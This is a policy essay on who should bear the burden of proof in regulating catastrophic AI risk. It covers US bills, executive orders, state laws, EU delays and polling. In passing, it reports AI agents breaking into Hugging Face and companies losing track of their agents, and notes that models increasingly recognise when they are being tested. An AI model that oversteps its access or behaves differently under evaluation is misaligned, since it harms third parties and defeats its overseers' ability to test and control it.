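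Nobody knows how to prove this, as *Taking control* acknowledges. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. A drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects, but no one can run a trial of a catastrophe. Requiring proof that nobody can provide amounts to a ban, and legislators who vote for it should know that. Some supporters want a ban for now, while others want conditions that a careful company could meet. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends serious consideration of government approval for frontier models, but acknowledges that several things must be in place before regulators apply it.

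How people interpret a test can also implicitly decide who bears the burden of proof. Many companies test models for dangerous abilities and release them if they find none. *Taking control* objects that this reverses the burden of proof, because development continues until somebody finds a danger. The objection has become stronger since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and warn that failing to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

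Some companies have instead treated inconclusive tests as a reason to act. In 2025 several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release, although nobody had shown that the danger was real. They still released the models. People who accept this stricter burden of proof for an extra safeguard may well reject it for a ban without being inconsistent, because a safeguard does far less harm if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

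### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the legislator's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects is slow to collect and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They may not agree with every line, but evidently people who disagree about regulation could work from a common description of the problem. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

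The report's own timetable illustrates the dilemma. It came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a legislator relying on the most thorough assessment available would have found nothing about it there. Major laws usually take years to write and put into effect.

Bengio and colleagues also explain why time alone may not help. Test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. A government that waits three years could learn a lot about today's models and still know as little as it does now about the models on sale by then.

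### Rules worth having under either burden

Casper and colleagues' 15 goals, which include incident reporting and outside testing, are mainly meant to produce evidence. They are equally useful whichever side has to prove its case, as the invented example can show.

Suppose the estimates of 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, and a programme of outside testing could show which one is. If developers bear the burden of proof, the $1 billion rule goes ahead by default. The tests then have an even chance of showing that it is a waste, which would save $0.9 billion, so they are worth $450 million on average. If supporters bear the burden, there is no rule by default. The tests then have an even chance of showing that one is needed, for a gain of $4 billion, so they are worth $2 billion on average. Real tests are much less decisive, but even with a one-in-ten chance of identifying the right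 estimate, they would be worth $45 million if developers bear the burden and $200 million if supporters do. A $20 million programme would be worth well over its cost in either case.

This assumes that the answer comes before the disaster and that legislators act on it. The gain is also larger when supporters of regulation bear the burden of proof, so people who insist on evidence before regulation have the most reason to pay for that evidence.

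Warnings can help direct the search for evidence. Casper and colleagues cite the history of the ozone layer, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look. Under an incident-reporting law, companies could likewise be asked about the specific behaviour that researchers have warned about.

A reporting requirement on its own gives developers a reason to look less hard for problems, as it gave the chemical companies. Developers also cannot report what they miss, as OpenAI at first missed the attack on Hugging Face. Outside testing partly solves this, because the company no longer decides how hard to look. Bengio and colleagues say that the current lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well companies' precautions work, though China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures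 that produce more evidence.

### Whether evidence rules delay stronger ones

Some people who want strict laws object that a legislature can pass a reporting law and then tell voters it has dealt with the problem. They also point out that tobacco companies used calls for more research as a tactic. But those companies chose what to study, and a law that lets a regulator choose the research questions is harder to misuse in that way.

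A bigger danger is that politicians will require evidence from AI developers in exchange for a ban on stronger rules. In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would also have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. But for three years, states could not make or enforce laws aimed at the development of AI models. If the first audit found something alarming, California could not respond with such a law until Congress acted or the three years ran out.

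The audits do not cause that problem. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another bill from the same month, which would mainly require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Preemption can also come with much tougher rules. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Legislators can judge the reporting duties and the preemption separately, even when a bill's drafters would prefer them not to.

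People who fear heavy regulation object that evidence rules will grow into it. Casper and colleagues answer that this will happen only if the evidence persuades people. That answer is especially awkward for those who want supporters of regulation to bear the burden of proof, because they asked for evidence that would persuade a sceptical legislature. They can still fairly worry that the rules will only ever grow, since a regulator with a budget for testing rarely reports that no more testing is needed.

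A legislature could meet both objections by writing into the law how test results would change the rules. Several AI companies already make "if-then" commitments to take specified precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A law could likewise require government approval for new models if outside testers found a specified danger, and end its testing requirements after some years if they did not. Neither side would gain much by exaggerating the range of expert estimates, because the rules would depend on test results. It should take many more reassuring tests to relax a rule than alarming ones to tighten it, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, while one that fails may have performed below its ability.

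## Which side gains from stressing uncertainty now

No federal law requires American developers to show that a frontier model is safe, so doubt still favours developers. But opponents of regulation have gained less from uncertainty since 2025 than this would suggest, because policymakers mostly argued about competition with China, the cost of compliance, and whether the states or Washington should make the rules.

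### The 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House had approved a ten-year version in May. Supporters of the block said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents talked mainly about protecting children, musicians whose voices AI can copy, and the right of states to pass their own laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the block, had briefly accepted a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians, then decided that the exceptions were too weak.

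Catastrophic risk was a minor theme in that debate, and people who wanted states to regulate AI also used uncertainty to make their case. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing that it contained the block, wrote in June 2025 that "we have no idea" what AI would be capable of in ten years, so preventing states from regulating it was potentially dangerous. Zoe Lofgren had started from similar uncertainty in 2024 and concluded that California should wait. Greene's argument is a good one, because a ten-year block also commits legislators for a long time without their knowing what AI will do. Anyone who thinks strict AI laws are premature for that reason should have the same worry about the block.

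Senators disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn's compromise collapsed, the block was certain to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. The vote does not show how many senators would have accepted a shorter block, or what they thought about the danger from AI.

### An order that states ignored

In November 2025, Republicans tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws by circulating new legislative language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, and Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December.

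A president cannot cancel a state law by order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Trump instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states that had AI laws. The White House promised not to target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children, but made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk.

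Trump's reasons were the economy and China. The "minimally burdensome" standard is about how much of a burden a law imposes, so a law could fail it even if the evidence of danger were strong. Officials also objected to some laws on ideological grounds. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal from July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.

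Six months after the order, there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money. Legislators, some of them Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) names two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, who were still pursuing state rules. The order may have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, which a count of bills cannot show.

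### Restrictions without a law

In June 2026 the administration itself restricted AI models because of a danger that had not yet caused a disaster. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, which criminals could exploit. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), Trump then barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline days after unveiling them. Two weeks later, officials let a small group of security firms and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said only customers the administration approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

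Officials were acting on evidence of what the models could do, the kind California's experts had recommended in 2025. Uncertainty favoured restriction here, partly because nobody had to win a vote first. The danger was also much narrower than extinction.

The episode also bears on the accusation that the warnings are advertising. David Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If that was a sales pitch, it backfired, because it helped to get Anthropic's own products withdrawn.

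The rules behind these decisions are unclear. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an order letting agencies review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could have the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials finished a testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

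Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which test result would stop a release, or whether an inconclusive result would count against the developer. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, said this kind of government control should not become "the long-term default". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no such interest, also think measures that bypass the legislature need an unusually strong justification.

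### From "unproven" to "hoax"

Lofgren wrote in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties, a position she could revise if evidence emerged. Scribner reports that on 14 September 2026, Trump told Jensen Huang over a loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Trump was claiming to know that there was no danger, rather than expressing doubt about it.

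A hoax also requires someone to be deceiving people deliberately, and Trump suggested "political people" and China, according to The Straits Times. To support this, he would need evidence that the people warning about AI do not believe their own warnings, but most of the available evidence suggests that they do. Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology.

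Calling the danger "unproven" leads to different policies than calling it a "hoax". Testing and incident reports are worth paying for if the danger is merely unproven, but if it is a hoax, its probability is zero and even a very cheap safety rule wastes money.

Trump has not acted as if he believed that. Fifteen days after the call, he announced the voluntary accord, under which companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking into other systems. The same day, he ordered the government to call the technology "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new name is mostly branding, but Trump plainly did not doubt that AI is powerful.

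Trump appealed to a kind of uncertainty when he had to explain why companies should police themselves. He told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex, and that the authorities would "nab" anyone who misused them (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outsiders do find the models hard to examine, but one reason is that companies decide how much access to give them, which a law could change.

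Trump has therefore moved from "unproven" to "hoax", but opponents of regulation in general have not. Huang's phrase, "not grounded in science", is close to the older complaint that the risk is unproven. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made the House's earlier proposals on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". His argument for delay will remain usable because AI will keep changing, but it also supports a law that lets a regulator update the details. It would take a count of speeches and letters over several years, rather than a few prominent quotations, to show how the whole debate has changed.

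Supporters of regulation have also become more certain. Two days after the call, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI poses substantial catastrophic risks and "plausibly existential" ones (ARI, 2026). The summer's break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose track of their agents, but they do not clearly show a risk of extinction. The letter's argument about trust is stronger. If companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, Congress has a reason to require audits whatever the probability of disaster.

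### Audits by promise

The accord at first had no timetable. In early December the White House published dates that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company sets up an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor, and announces a timetable for technical controls.
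- **By 31 January 2027:** each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord lets companies say that outsiders check their work while the companies still control what those outsiders see.

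### Three bills in Congress, none of them law

The Great American AI Act, the June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, paired audits with a three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe now both opposed preemption.

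House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until the House had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

By December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the last row, which is an inference from it.

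| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the government can block it |
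| If tests are inconclusive | The developer can probably go ahead | The developer probably has to wait | Depends on how the regulator writes the standards |

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let the regulator limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three proposals, consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

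None of the three would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, Trahan had proposed a freeze. The change may be due to the break-ins and the whistleblowers, the hostile reception of the June draft, or the Democratic victory in November. Outsiders can't separate their effects.

In October *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei outlined a more demanding law in a public essay. Asking for weaker rules in private than in public fits the charge that Anthropic's warnings serve its reputation, though the criticism in October may also have persuaded the company to ask for more.

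The proposals lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Opponents can therefore rely on the veto without having to persuade anyone that the danger is speculative.

### The states kept disclosure and dropped the bans

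California dropped SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing dangerous models when it wrote SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act lost a similar ban within a year. The New York legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, just over a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it.

| | As the legislature passed it | After Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|
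| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul also added a state office to oversee developers. She presented the law as building on California's, so that the two leading technology states would have a common standard. This answers the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws and explains why she copied so much of SB 53, but not why both states settled on the milder text. Doubt about the danger may have made the ban harder to defend, though companies had also lobbied against it, citing cost.

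The effect of uncertainty is easier to see in the case of disclosure. The experts Newsom appointed recommended transparency because so little was known. An Illinois bill goes further and would require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. It passed with almost unanimous support, including from Republicans, and was waiting for the governor's signature in June 2026, according to ABC News.

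Colorado's repealed law dealt with bias in decisions about people's lives, which critics of "hypothetical" risks usually want legislators to address first. California's and New York's laws, which deal with disasters that have not happened, survived. Cost explains this better than the quality of the evidence, which would have favored Colorado's law. That law reached many ordinary businesses that use AI, while the other two put most of their duties on a handful of very rich developers.

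### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, and a main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies gained time because of uncertainty about how to comply, rather than doubt about catastrophic risk. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera, but his call is not binding.

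### What the polls asked

Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Their summary omits the question asked and the percentages, and both matter, as these polls from 2025 show.

| Pollster | Choice offered to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
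| Pew Research Center | Worry more that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | 58% to 21% |
| Future of Life Institute | Develop superhuman AI only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; or develop it as quickly as possible | 64% to 5% |

Gallup mentioned slower progress as a drawback of rules, but not higher costs or a Chinese lead, the drawbacks that opponents stress. It also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft would have chosen the same answer as someone who fears extinction. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the 64% in its poll includes both people who would accept proof of safety and people who want a permanent ban. Still, its question comes closest to measuring who people think should bear the burden of proof, and few respondents wanted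 to put speed first.

All three polls predate the Hugging Face break-in and Trump's call, so they are a baseline and don't measure opinion in December 2026. They also show that majorities supported regulation long before Congress came close to acting, so a lack of public support has not been the main obstacle.

In the same survey, Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A person who distrusts OpenAI may conclude either that Altman exaggerates the danger in his warnings or that it is worse than he admits. Only the first conclusion helps opponents of regulation, and a poll question about trust in general does not show which one people hold.

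### Whether doubt changes anyone's mind

Politicians on both sides act as if these messages work. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments don't show whether they do, because participants rated harms, not laws, and read nothing that called the warnings unproven, a hoax or a plot by large companies.

Climate research hints that a message of doubt can cancel a true and well-supported statement. In a 2017 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, which raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition from people who deny human-caused warming, and their estimate fell by about 9 points. Those who saw both ended up almost where they had started. But the researchers were measuring beliefs about scientists, and AI has no comparable consensus for a petition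 to dispute.

Researchers could show every participant in an experiment the same warning about AI and the same bill. One group would then read that the danger is unproven, another that it is a hoax, and another that large companies want the bill to crush their rivals. A control group would read nothing else. The researchers should ask about a reporting law and a ban separately. The message about large companies could well backfire, because people who distrust those companies may want the government to watch them more closely.

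### A verdict for each arena

| Arena and kind of rule | Who is ahead in December 2026 | Part that uncertainty played |
|---|---|---|
| White House, disclosure and audits | Companies, which promise audits but have no legal duty to arrange them | Some, since Trump cited the models' complexity |
| White House, binding limits | Neither side, because officials restrict releases without a published rule | A good deal, on the side of restriction |
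| Congress, disclosure | Opponents, because no bill has passed | Less than the dispute over state laws |
| Congress, binding limits | Opponents, though the proposals are getting stronger | Impossible to separate from the likely veto |
| California and New York, disclosure | Supporters | A good deal, on the side of the rules |
| California and New York, binding limits | Opponents | Impossible to separate from cost and the wish for matching laws |
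| European Union, high-risk duties | Companies, which have more time | Doubt about standards, not about catastrophe |
| United Nations, any rule | Nobody, because there is no decision | None that can be measured |

Stressing uncertainty now helps supporters of disclosure more than their opponents, at least in the states, because not knowing how large the risk is gives legislators a reason to make companies report what they do know. It still helps opponents of binding limits, who can say that legislators would be guessing. The main exception is the June 2026 restrictions, which concerned an ability that testers could measure.

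Opponents who call the danger a hoax give up this advantage. An opponent who says the evidence is thin can accept an audit and wait for the result, while Trump has committed himself to one result in advance. If the auditors the companies hire this month find a serious problem, he will find it harder to explain than Lofgren would.
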